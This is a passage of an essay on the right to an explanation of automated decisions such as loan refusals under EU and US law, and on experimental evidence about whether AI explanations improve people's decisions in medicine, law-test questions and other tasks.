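The first difficulty varies with the system. If a loan model uses a dozen facts about the applicant, the bank can change one, run the model again and see how the result changes. Taylor's own article partly answers the second difficulty by allowing that a system may reflect the reasons of the company that uses it, though companies often keep these secret. The law can compel a company to disclose its reasons, but if its only reason is that a pattern predicts repayment, Taylor is right that the applicant's question about loan history has no good answer. Taylor doesn't regard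 the burden as decisive, and American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s.

Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a lender's system consistently favours the rich, people can object without knowing how it does so. Judging outcomes is a sound way to detect unfairness across groups, but Taylor admits that someone still has to show how it would protect autonomy. For example, a borrower who has been refused a loan can't plan her next application from statistics about who gets loans.

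In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject the right in most cases. They consider versions of the right that would explain a specific bureaucratic decision, that rest on the idea that public decisions need publicly acceptable reasons, or that would explain a whole system. They think each is superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions elsewhere in public policy. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to expose an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

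The rarity of errors is a weaker objection to a right to explanation than it seems. A right to inspect one's credit file helps only people whose files contain an error, but people can't tell whether theirs does until they look. The case for a right to explanation depends on how much harm the rare errors do and how much it costs to explain the other decisions. That cost may be small for a bank with a simple scoring model. The objection is stronger against a right to explanations from every institution and system.

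Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) object to the argument from self-advocacy. To support self-advocacy, an explanation must be reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it. They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy when a decision-maker has to discover the right criteria and cannot set them in advance.

Suppose one lender refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income, which an applicant can check with a calculator. A second lender uses software trained to predict who will repay. The software makes fewer mistakes, but each refusal depends on hundreds of weak signals. A short summary of them would be inaccurate, and the applicant couldn't check the full list. If the law required explanations to be both true and checkable, the second lender would have to adopt the first lender's cruder rule and would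 turn away more people who would have repaid.

Cordasco and Véliz find the same trade-off in human decisions. They conclude that the interest in self-advocacy cannot support a general right to detailed explanations, although legality, fairness or trust may require them in particular settings. The amount of accuracy at stake varies by field. Rudin's examples suggest that readable models often do about as well as black boxes on tables of meaningful facts, which are what consumer credit uses. The argument is more convincing for tasks such as spotting promising researchers from their writing.

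One response is to accept the loss. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* concludes that the right is feasible only with interpretable models. Buijsman prefers to change what the AI does. He advises against systems that largely replace human decisions and leave people to check the outputs. He thinks that in other roles even an opaque system can support a high-risk decision that people can explain. For instance, a bank's software could look for missing documents and suspicious entries, while a loan officer decides by published criteria and gives the reasons.

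### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When it allows such a decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can state her view, contest the decision and have a human review it. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. A right to an explanation of a decision appears only in recital 71, part of the introductory text that courts use to interpret the regulation. Scholars have therefore long disagreed over whether the GDPR creates such a right.

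The EU's Court of Justice has given the articles more force. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes the Court's 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The Court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply to an agency even when the lender makes the final decision.

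A later case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a 10-euro-a-month contract to a customer known in the case as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), CK's credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had neither given her meaningful information nor adequately explained why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling then asked exactly what the company had to do.

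In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit scoring company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a customer's data. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that the company can still keep the algorithm itself secret. If the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

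Because the explanation must cover what was "actually applied", a company would not meet the standard by composing a sensible case for the refusal afterwards, without regard to what its system had done. But the judgment doesn't require the company to show that the refusal was right. A true account of the calculation might help CK find an error, but if there was no error, she would still not know why someone with a good score was too great a risk for 10 euros a month.

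The EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation in Article 86, which Górski quotes in full. It applies when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Those elements concern the decision rather than the software, so they could include considerations that a loan officer added. The article doesn't specify whether they are the considerations that led to the decision or the ones that justify it.

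Article 86 may not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems of this type from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in the postponed part, so a lender could argue that Article 86 has no high-risk systems to cover until December 2027.

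Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are on the high-risk list, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes, but Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski argues that Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive already provides it. That article entitles borrowers to a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, it applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing of personal data. But its wording is so vague that the explanation could be anything from a notice that the bank used AI to a full set of formulas.

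American law requires less and is more definite. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons. Under the federal regulation, the lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. But the regulation's official commentary allows the lender to name a factor without describing how or why it counted against her. The lender can therefore give "length of residence" as a reason without answering the question Taylor's mortgage applicant would ask next.

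### One refusal under each rule

Suppose a woman applies for a loan. She takes home €36,000 a year, spends 30% of it on existing debts and has one year of loan history. The bank, which is invented, calculates

score = 20 + income in thousands − ½ × debt percentage + 2 × years of loan history.

She gets 20 + 36 − 15 + 2 = 43 points. The bank requires 50, and its loan officers always follow the score.

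To rank the reasons, the bank compares her with its average successful borrower, who takes home €40,000, spends 20% of it on debts and has six years of loan history. That borrower scores 62. The applicant falls short by 4 points on income, 5 on debts and 10 on loan history. Here is what each rule might lead the bank to tell her, on a reasonable reading:

| Rule | What the bank tells her | What it describes or justifies |
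|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | We scored your income, debts and loan history. You got 43 points and needed 50. Your short history cost you most. With four and a half years, you would have passed. | Describes the model |
| GDPR, Article 22 | You can state your view, contest the refusal and have a person review it. | Neither; gives her a procedure |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Our software calculated the score in this way, it carries these risks, and it decided the outcome. You can ask for a review. | Describes the model and its effect |
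| AI Act, Article 86: role | Software produced your score, and a loan officer followed it. | Describes the model's role |
| AI Act, Article 86: main elements | We refused because your loan history is short and you already have substantial debts. | Describes the bank's grounds; justifies the refusal only if they are good ones |
| US principal reasons | Length of loan history; debts in relation to income. | Describes the model |
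| Vredenburgh's proposal | We count loan history because people who have repaid loans before default less often. Borrowers who reduce their debts are generally better able to repay a new loan. | Justifies the rule and describes what causes repayment |

Most of the legal answers are about the score. The applicant learns that having only one year of loan history counted against her, but not why the bank should prefer someone with six years. The bank's reply in the last row would have to be true. If loan history predicts repayment only because richer people have more of it, the applicant could reasonably object that the bank is refusing her for being poor.

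A description of the model can still help her when the law has already settled what information a lender may consider. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. Some researchers have tried to score borrowers from their social networks. If this bank did that, learning which data it used would be enough to give her a strong case against it, because the directive already provides the normative reason.

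*An Uninterpretable Right* is more pessimistic and calls the European rights reassuring but ultimately misleading, because legal reasoning and machine reasoning don't match. This criticism seems too sweeping for a points score like the bank's, where the same few facts appear in both the calculation and the letter. The mismatch is more worrying when the letter has to summarise a large network.

### Where advice to applicants goes wrong

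The bank could also tell the applicant what to change. She would reach 50 points with €7,000 more income, with debt payments of 16% instead of 30%, or with three and a half more years of loan history. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) examines such advice together with the American statements of reasons, since both mention only a few features. It identifies several assumptions on which the usefulness of the advice depends.

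One assumption is that a change in the model's inputs corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose a car loan accounts for 14 of the applicant's 30 percentage points of debt and is also her only account with any history. If she pays it off, her score rises by 7 points, as the bank told her. But if the bank counts only open accounts, she also loses the 2 points for her year of history and ends up with 48, so the bank's advice was wrong about the result of following it, even though it described the formula correctly.

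The advice also assumes that software can determine from past data which changes are comparably difficult. Earning an extra €7,000 may be feasible for someone who can work overtime but impossible for someone who cares for a parent. The advice also treats the loan as separate from the rest of the applicant's life. She might qualify by paying off debts with her pension savings, but be worse off overall.

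The model must also stay the same while the applicant waits three and a half years for loan history, but the bank may retrain it or raise the threshold in that time. Finally, the advice assumes that increasing a favorable factor always helps and that the bank decides only whether to lend. With 50 points the applicant might get a loan, but at the bank's highest interest rate.

The bank could give a rejected loan applicant better advice if it knew more about her circumstances, but she would then have to disclose more of her private life to it. Barocas and colleagues see this as a paradox, because the explanations are supposed to respect people's autonomy. Letting the bank choose the advice also gives it power over what she tries to change. More detailed advice would reveal more of the model, which the bank wants to keep secret.

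Vredenburgh's causal explanations avoid some of these problems. General evidence that lower debts make people better able to repay still holds when a bank changes its threshold. It also discourages tricks such as asking for higher credit limits. But this applicant wouldn't learn from it how close she had come to being accepted, or whether the bank would accept her next time.

### Whether the bank should justify the refusal instead

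Górski argues that consumers need "justifiable" AI. Like Babic and colleagues, Górski points to judges, who must give legal grounds for a ruling but need not explain what moved them to make it. Górski also compares a bank that uses a credit score with a judge who consults an expert. The judge usually follows the expert's opinion but cannot simply report that an expert gave it. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, by contrast, officials relied on opaque risk tools that contributed to discrimination against families, and could offer little justification beyond the tools' output.

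A proper justification, on this view, sets out the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, and argues from them to the decision. Górski reads the right to an explanation in EU law as including such a justification, and finds some support in official guidelines on the GDPR, which call for a reason as well as a description of the system. Under the guidelines, the lender should state which categories of data it used and how it used them, and also explain why those data are pertinent.

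The bank might write to the invented applicant that she takes home €3,000 a month, of which €900 goes to existing debts and €1,500 to rent and living costs. The new loan would cost €450 a month, leaving her €150, but the bank's lending policy requires at least €300 for emergencies. She can understand this explanation at once and check every figure, and it gives a sensible reason not to lend to her.

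It also has nothing to do with how the bank decided. The score doesn't use living costs, and the largest factor in it was her loan history, which the letter doesn't mention. Suppose she replies that she has moved in with her sister and now spends only €1,200 on rent and living costs. That leaves €450, so the bank's stated reason no longer holds, but her score is still 43. If the bank wrote the budget only to make the refusal sound reasonable, it will refuse her again and look for another reason.

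She would win if the bank had to reconsider the application using the reason it had given. The bank would then have a strong motive to decide for that reason to begin with. Peters observed that people who state a reason tend to stick to it, whereas a model doesn't, so someone else would have to hold the bank to the reason in its letter. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment also constrains the bank, because a bank that must describe the principles it actually applied cannot cite a budget it never used. A justification is more useful to the applicant than the formula, provided the bank must either have decided for the reason it states or be willing to change its decision when that reason turns out to be wrong.

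## Whether explanations improve decisions

Many people want AI outputs explained, apart from any concern about rights, because they expect explanations to improve decisions. A doctor who sees why a program recommends a treatment is supposed to be better able to follow good recommendations and reject bad ones. Researchers can test this by giving some people the program's answer alone and others the same answer with an explanation, but most don't. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) cites a review in which almost 60% of 512 articles on explainable AI contained no evaluation, and another in which only 20% of more than 300 papers included tests with users.

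### What an explanation can add

Decision theory provides a yardstick for such tests. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, treat an explanation as a signal and ask how much better someone can decide by using it. The value of information is the best average payoff a person can get by acting on a signal, minus the best they can get without it:

value = R(with the signal) − R(without the signal).

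Guo and colleagues give the example of a doctor who must decide whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a biopsy of a healthy patient scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5. Suppose 40 of 100 patients are ill. If the doctor knows nothing else, she does best by ordering no biopsies, which scores 0.5 on average, since ordering one for everybody would score 0.4. Now suppose X-rays sort the patients into two groups of 50, with 35 ill patients in the first and 5 in the second. If she orders biopsies only for the first group, she averages 0.7 there and 0.5 in the second, or 0.6 overall. The X-rays are therefore worth 0.1. For a decision of this kind, they estimated a value of about 0.12 from real hospital records.

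Suppose a program reads each X-ray and adds a heat map to explain its output. Guo and colleagues prove that the map can't improve the decisions of an ideal reader who already has the X-ray and the program's output. The program computes the map from only those two things, so the map can't separate ill patients from healthy ones any better than they do. Statisticians call such a signal a "garbling" of the original information. The program's output also can't help an ideal reader who has everything the program used, because she already draws every conclusion that the data support.

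Real doctors do not always make full use of the information they have. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about the paper, Jessica Hullman describes two ways an explanation can help them. It can give them information directly about the case, such as the probability that the prediction is right, or it can help them make better use of information they already have, for example by drawing attention to a shadow that a tired doctor has overlooked. An explanation can also give part of the input to someone who never saw it, such as a loan officer who receives only a score.

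The proof applies to arguments for an answer as well as explanations of how the model reached it. If a language model argues for palliative care using only the patient's file and the program's output, an ideal reader who has seen both learns nothing new from the argument. But an ordinary patient may learn a lot from it, because she doesn't know what the drugs do.

How much an explanation helps an ordinary user depends on whether it looks different when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its user follows it unless the explanation makes her doubt the answer. When she doubts it, she decides for herself and is right 70% of the time.

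| The explanation | Answers she doubts | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Looks equally convincing when the AI is wrong | None | 80 |
| Exposes half the errors | 10 wrong | 80 + 7 = 87 |
| Exposes half the errors but also casts doubt on 20 right answers | 10 wrong, 20 right | 87 − 6 = 81 |

With more than 23 false alarms, she would do better to follow the AI blindly.

Accuracy can rise even when an explanation doesn't expose any of the AI's errors. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases, and a user follows it in 60 cases out of 100, picked roughly at random. In the other 40 she relies on her own judgment, which is right half the time. She gets 48 + 20 = 68 cases right. An explanation that persuades her to follow the AI every time raises this to 80. If researchers report only average accuracy, readers can't tell whether an explanation improved people's judgment or just led them to follow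 the AI more often. Researchers therefore need to report separately what people do when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

### Heat maps and lists of features

The older kind of explanation has had little effect on decisions. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI, about half of which included explanations. The explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5% of the time, and with the AI's prediction they were right 87.7% of the time. Adding a heat map raised this to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

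Users' opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its effect on their decisions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for patients described on a screen. An AI suggestion changed the doses they prescribed, but adding a list of important features had no further effect. The doctors' reports of the list's usefulness were unrelated to whether it had affected their prescriptions. Yet many studies measure understanding, trust or satisfaction instead of decisions.

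Röber and colleagues mention two earlier studies, including one by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in which explanations did not help people spot wrong predictions. The choice of cases can produce more favourable results. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers showed participants only correct advice, so anything that made people follow the AI more often would have improved their accuracy.

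When an explanation improves decisions, it can be hard to tell why. Guo and colleagues reanalysed data from an experiment on fake hotel reviews and found that highlighting the words LIME identified as important raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, and the margins of error overlap. Random highlighting carries no information about the model, so much of the benefit may have come from something else, such as closer reading.

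Guo and colleagues reanalysed a second experiment, in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. Four kinds of explanation changed people's accuracy by at most 2 points. The researchers calculated that these explanations had almost nothing to add to what people could already work out. They recommend doing this calculation before running an experiment, since a null result on such a task is only weak evidence about the explanation method.

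Explanations did contain most of the relevant information when the question was about the model itself. Guo and colleagues trained one text model on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them. A list of the three internal features that mattered most contained nearly all the information needed to tell the two apart. But a language model standing in for a human auditor improved at this task by only 4 points, even with a list of five features.

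### Written reasons that increase deference

Muralidharan and colleagues propose having a second model argue for the recommendation, so experiments on reasons written by language models are relevant to their proposal as well as to explainable AI.

The closest test of their two-model design is an experiment on skin diagnosis by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. One model classified a photograph, and then a language model, GPT-4V, wrote reasons for that classification. The participants were 623 people without medical training. Each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, and the AI was right about exactly 10 of them. Their average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. The changes, in percentage points, depended on what came with the AI's answer:

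| With the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons look best overall, but the differences in the last column are not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, written reasons did more harm than the confidence score alone, and that difference is statistically significant. Their average benefit therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If the effects in the table stayed the same for a less accurate AI, written reasons would do worse than the bare answer once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%. This figure is rough because people might learn to trust a less accurate AI less.

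The written reasons rarely mentioned signs that were plainly absent from the photograph. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the reason given was that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign, and a layperson could see it in the photograph, so checking the reason would have made the wrong answer more convincing. Muralidharan and colleagues rely on the doctor and patient to notice when an argument is bad, but here the patient would have needed to know how much asymmetry a harmless mole can have.

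Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to the language model may have encouraged a confident tone. GPT-4V is also several generations old. A newer model might write more careful reasons, but they would still be written to support whatever answer it was given.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), a more recent experiment, found a similar pattern with smaller effects. In it, 240 people with some experience of used cars judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable. GPT-5.1 advised them and was right about 75% of the listings, as judged by three car experts. Some participants saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw written explanations, separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details, or both.

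People who saw only the AI's overall verdict were right 61.8% of the time, and those who saw everything were right 66.9% of the time. The second group followed correct advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). Both groups would have reached 75% by following the AI every time. Such shortfalls are common. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

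The separate verdicts did more harm than the explanations. When the photographs and the technical details led to the same verdict, showing participants this agreement lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. They apparently took it as confirmation. But the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was no more accurate when the two verdicts agreed, and both came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. The written explanations made people follow correct advice more often but had no clear effect on how often they rejected wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues report that Schemmer and colleagues had earlier found much the same for lists of important features.

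### Reasons that people can check

Explanations helped far more in an experiment with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 science and engineering students ten questions each. ChatGPT-5's answers were right on six of them. Each group of 20 students received a different kind of help:

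| With the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the last group did better than the AI's own 60%. It scored 24 points higher than the students who saw only the answer, with 16 points coming from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. So the explanations made students more willing to follow the AI and better at noticing its mistakes, though the students still left more than half of those mistakes uncorrected.

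An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student who reads that option C follows from the second premise can check whether it does. The skin photographs were different, because someone without training can confirm that a mole is asymmetrical but not that the asymmetry means cancer.

Explanations don't always help, even when people can see the whole problem. Cohen and colleagues also gave students visual puzzles that asked them to find the missing piece of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students got 37.0% right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. After an explanation, they got 48.8% right, but their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. In a second experiment with 100 students, no kind of explanation did significantly better than the answer alone. The researchers suggest that a description of shapes in words is hard to turn back into a picture.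 They also used different AI models for the puzzles and the LSAT questions, so the format of the problem may not be the only reason the results differed.

People can check answers to factual questions against sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults eight difficult questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw a language model's answer alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both. The model was right half the time. The last column of the table projects results for a model that is right 80% of the time, assuming people would treat its answers the same way.

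| With the AI's answer | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Average | Average if the AI were right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

Sources helped people whether the model was right or wrong, while explanations helped when it was right and did some harm when it was wrong. With a more accurate model, people would do best with both sources and explanations, because they would see fewer wrong answers. A company that tests only average accuracy might therefore add explanations to a good model and not notice that its users had become worse at catching errors.

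Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link to the sources. When the model was wrong, people who opened one were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers accidentally exposed the model's mistake by contradicting themselves. The one about Brazil began with "yes" but then gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People who read a contradictory explanation were right 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for people who read a consistent explanation of a wrong answer. If a developer edited out such contradictions without correcting the answer, readers would lose one of the few warnings they noticed.

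A written explanation may also discourage people from checking. Warren (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, let non-experts inspect the evidence behind an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. They relied on this evidence whatever else the system showed them, but consulted it less often when they also had a written explanation. They did turn to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed, which helps only if people can recognize a bad explanation.

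### How much expertise protects

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors, who had the harder task of naming the skin condition in a photograph. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's suggestions raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The doctors gained most when the AI gave only its answer (25.8 points) and least when it added written reasons (17.7 points), though this difference was not statistically significant. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy.

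In Zewe's MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu offers an explanation for this variation. A doctor already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's reasons against her training, while a layperson may use the same reasons to form an opinion.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The doctors were right about only one photograph in nine before they saw the advice, so their accuracy could not fall much. If the AI led a doctor to replace one wrong diagnosis with another, her score would not change. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task provides better evidence, because the students relied on the AI more than the doctors did.

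It also mattered whether doctors committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion. Among doctors who received written reasons, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the suggestion first. Some of these doctors would have missed the difficult cases anyway, so the figure doesn't measure deference precisely. But it suggests that doctors' expertise protects them better from the AI's mistakes when they use it before reading the AI's argument.

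Written reasons clearly helped the doctors in one way, by making their confidence match their accuracy better (a correlation of 0.49, against 0.08 without the AI). A doctor who knows when she is unsure can order a test or refer the patient to a specialist, though the experiment allowed neither.

In another experiment, experts seemed to benefit from step-by-step reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists on 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group with step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 12.2 points higher than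 the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group with the plain diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures give only mixed support for their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise the AI's errors. GPT-4 got 80% of its diagnoses right when it reasoned step by step, instead of 75%, so the radiologists who saw that reasoning also had better advice. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4% of cases) as with the plain diagnosis (30.6%).

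The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the advice's quality. In a statistical model that controlled for whether the AI was right, step-by-step reasoning still performed better than the other formats. But when they kept only the cases in which the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. That comparison left out many of the cases in which AI advice could have made a difference, so neither analysis settles whether the format itself helped.

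The list of five diagnoses had a clearer and worse effect. Radiologists who saw it followed a wrong first suggestion in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was right. The researchers suspect that a list of five seems complete to people. Doctors make such lists themselves to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early, but a list made by a machine can have the opposite effect.

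Experts can also misjudge evidence they have checked. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing the system's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because they corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

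The physicians also judged whether the sources supported the system's answer, and this judgment went along with large differences in what they did next:

| Situation | A source seemed to support the system | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right | Switched to the right answer in 76.9% of cases | Switched in 34.0% |
| Physician right, system wrong | Kept the right answer in 34.8% of cases | Kept it in 92.0% |

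The physicians had some reason to trust the sources, since the system was right about 92.9% of the questions for which most raters saw a supporting source and 65.8% of the others. But in 15 of the 23 cases where the physicians had been right and a source appeared to support a wrong answer, the source misled them. A textbook passage can be true and relevant without showing that the patient has the disease it describes.

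These cases are few, and because every physician saw the sources, the experiment can't show how they would have done with the answer alone. Still, it is evidence that expertise and checkable sources aren't enough by themselves. Both help when checking can reveal the error. The LSAT students could find a faulty step in the text in front of them, and readers of the Brazil explanation needed only simple arithmetic to check it. The physicians had to judge whether a general source applied to a particular case, which is often the hard part of a diagnosis.

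### Decisions without a single right answer

The experiments that measured accuracy all compared people's answers with ones settled in advance, such as a mole's diagnosis, an exam's answer key or three experts' judgment of car prices. The study of intensive-care doctors did not have such answers. It measured only how far the advice changed their prescriptions, not whether the new doses were better. None of the experiments tested whether people chose a treatment that suited a particular patient's values.

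This limits what the experiments can show about Alice's case. The results for written reasons suggest that a patient may accept a poor argument because it is fluent. But a patient who can't judge the shape of a mole may still judge well whether she would put up with nausea for six more months. She could find an argument that depends on her own wishes easier to check than one that depends on medicine, a possibility these experiments did not test.

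The decision-theory standard can account for patients' different values by including them in the payoffs. Suppose an explanation persuades the two patients who rate a month on chemotherapy at 0.7 and 0.4 to accept the tool's recommendation of palliative care. That is the better choice for the second patient, but the first gets 8.0 quality-adjusted months instead of 11.2 with chemotherapy. An experiment that counted palliative care as the right answer for both would wrongly record the first patient's decision as correct.

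Researchers could avoid this by asking patients what matters to them before they see any recommendation. They could then give some patients the recommendation alone, others an explanation of how the model reached it, and others an argument based on their stated wishes. Afterwards, they could compare each patient's choice with those wishes. They would also need to include wrong recommendations, or safe simulations of them, to test whether patients could reject an argument that did not suit them.

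Even this would treat the patient's first answers as fixed, although an explanation can give her a good reason to change them. A reader of Hullman's post imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it, and explains that the department mistreats women. On learning this, the student might enrol out of indignation, because she cares about more than avoiding regret. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where researchers have defined the decision problem wrongly. If a study scored students only on how much they later regretted their choice, it would count the explanation as harmful.

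## What could be given instead of transparency

Three philosophers proposed Justifiable AI, in which a second model argues for a black box's recommendation, and argued that transparency does not supply justifiability. Two of them now go further and argue that justifiability makes transparency unnecessary, because it is at least as good as transparency for every purpose people want transparency to serve. They consider four purposes: fair procedure, planning, challenging decisions and trust. They assume that a person makes the final decision and is free to reject the system's recommendation.

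### Fair procedure

Their test case is Sam, a Black man with a credit score of 680 who applies for a loan. The bank's biased black box recommends refusing him, and the second model's explanation is that his score is below 720. For white applicants in a similar position, the threshold is 660. Either threshold would reflect a reasonable attitude to risk, so the banker, who doesn't remember earlier cases in detail, agrees every time.

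The two philosophers argue that an explanation of Sam's refusal wouldn't expose this double standard, which shows only across many decisions. They think even a fully readable model wouldn't settle whether the procedure is fair. Past injustice has left Black Americans with less wealth and lower-yielding investments, so race carries some information about repayment that isn't in a bank's other data. A model that predicts repayment equally well for every group may therefore use race or a proxy for it. In their view, this can make the results unjust without making the procedure unfair.

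Under this proposal, auditors would compare the stated reasons instead. "Refused because 680 is below 720" and "accepted because 680 is above 660" can't both reflect the bank's standard, and an auditor can see this without knowing anything about the model.

*Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) supports part of this argument. A counterfactual explanation may show that an applicant of another race would have got the loan, even though the developers used race to equalise error rates between groups. If a model instead discriminates by postcode, race will not appear in the explanation. One person's explanation can therefore raise a false alarm or miss a real problem.

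The proposed audit works in Sam's case because the second model's explanations always cite a credit score. A model whose explanations could draw on many facts could avoid the contradiction. Its explanations might cite Sam's short time in his job when he is refused, but cite savings when a white applicant who has been in her job just as briefly is approved. If the bank records ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are 1,024 possible combinations, so 2,000 files would contain an average of about two applicants per combination. The auditor would struggle to find pairs who differ only in race.

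Testing the black box directly, as in the kidney queue, would be easier: change Sam's race and the facts that stand in for it, and see whether the output changes. The test shows what the output depends on without requiring anyone to understand the whole model, which is a modest form of transparency. The two philosophers themselves count a successful post hoc explanation as partial transparency.

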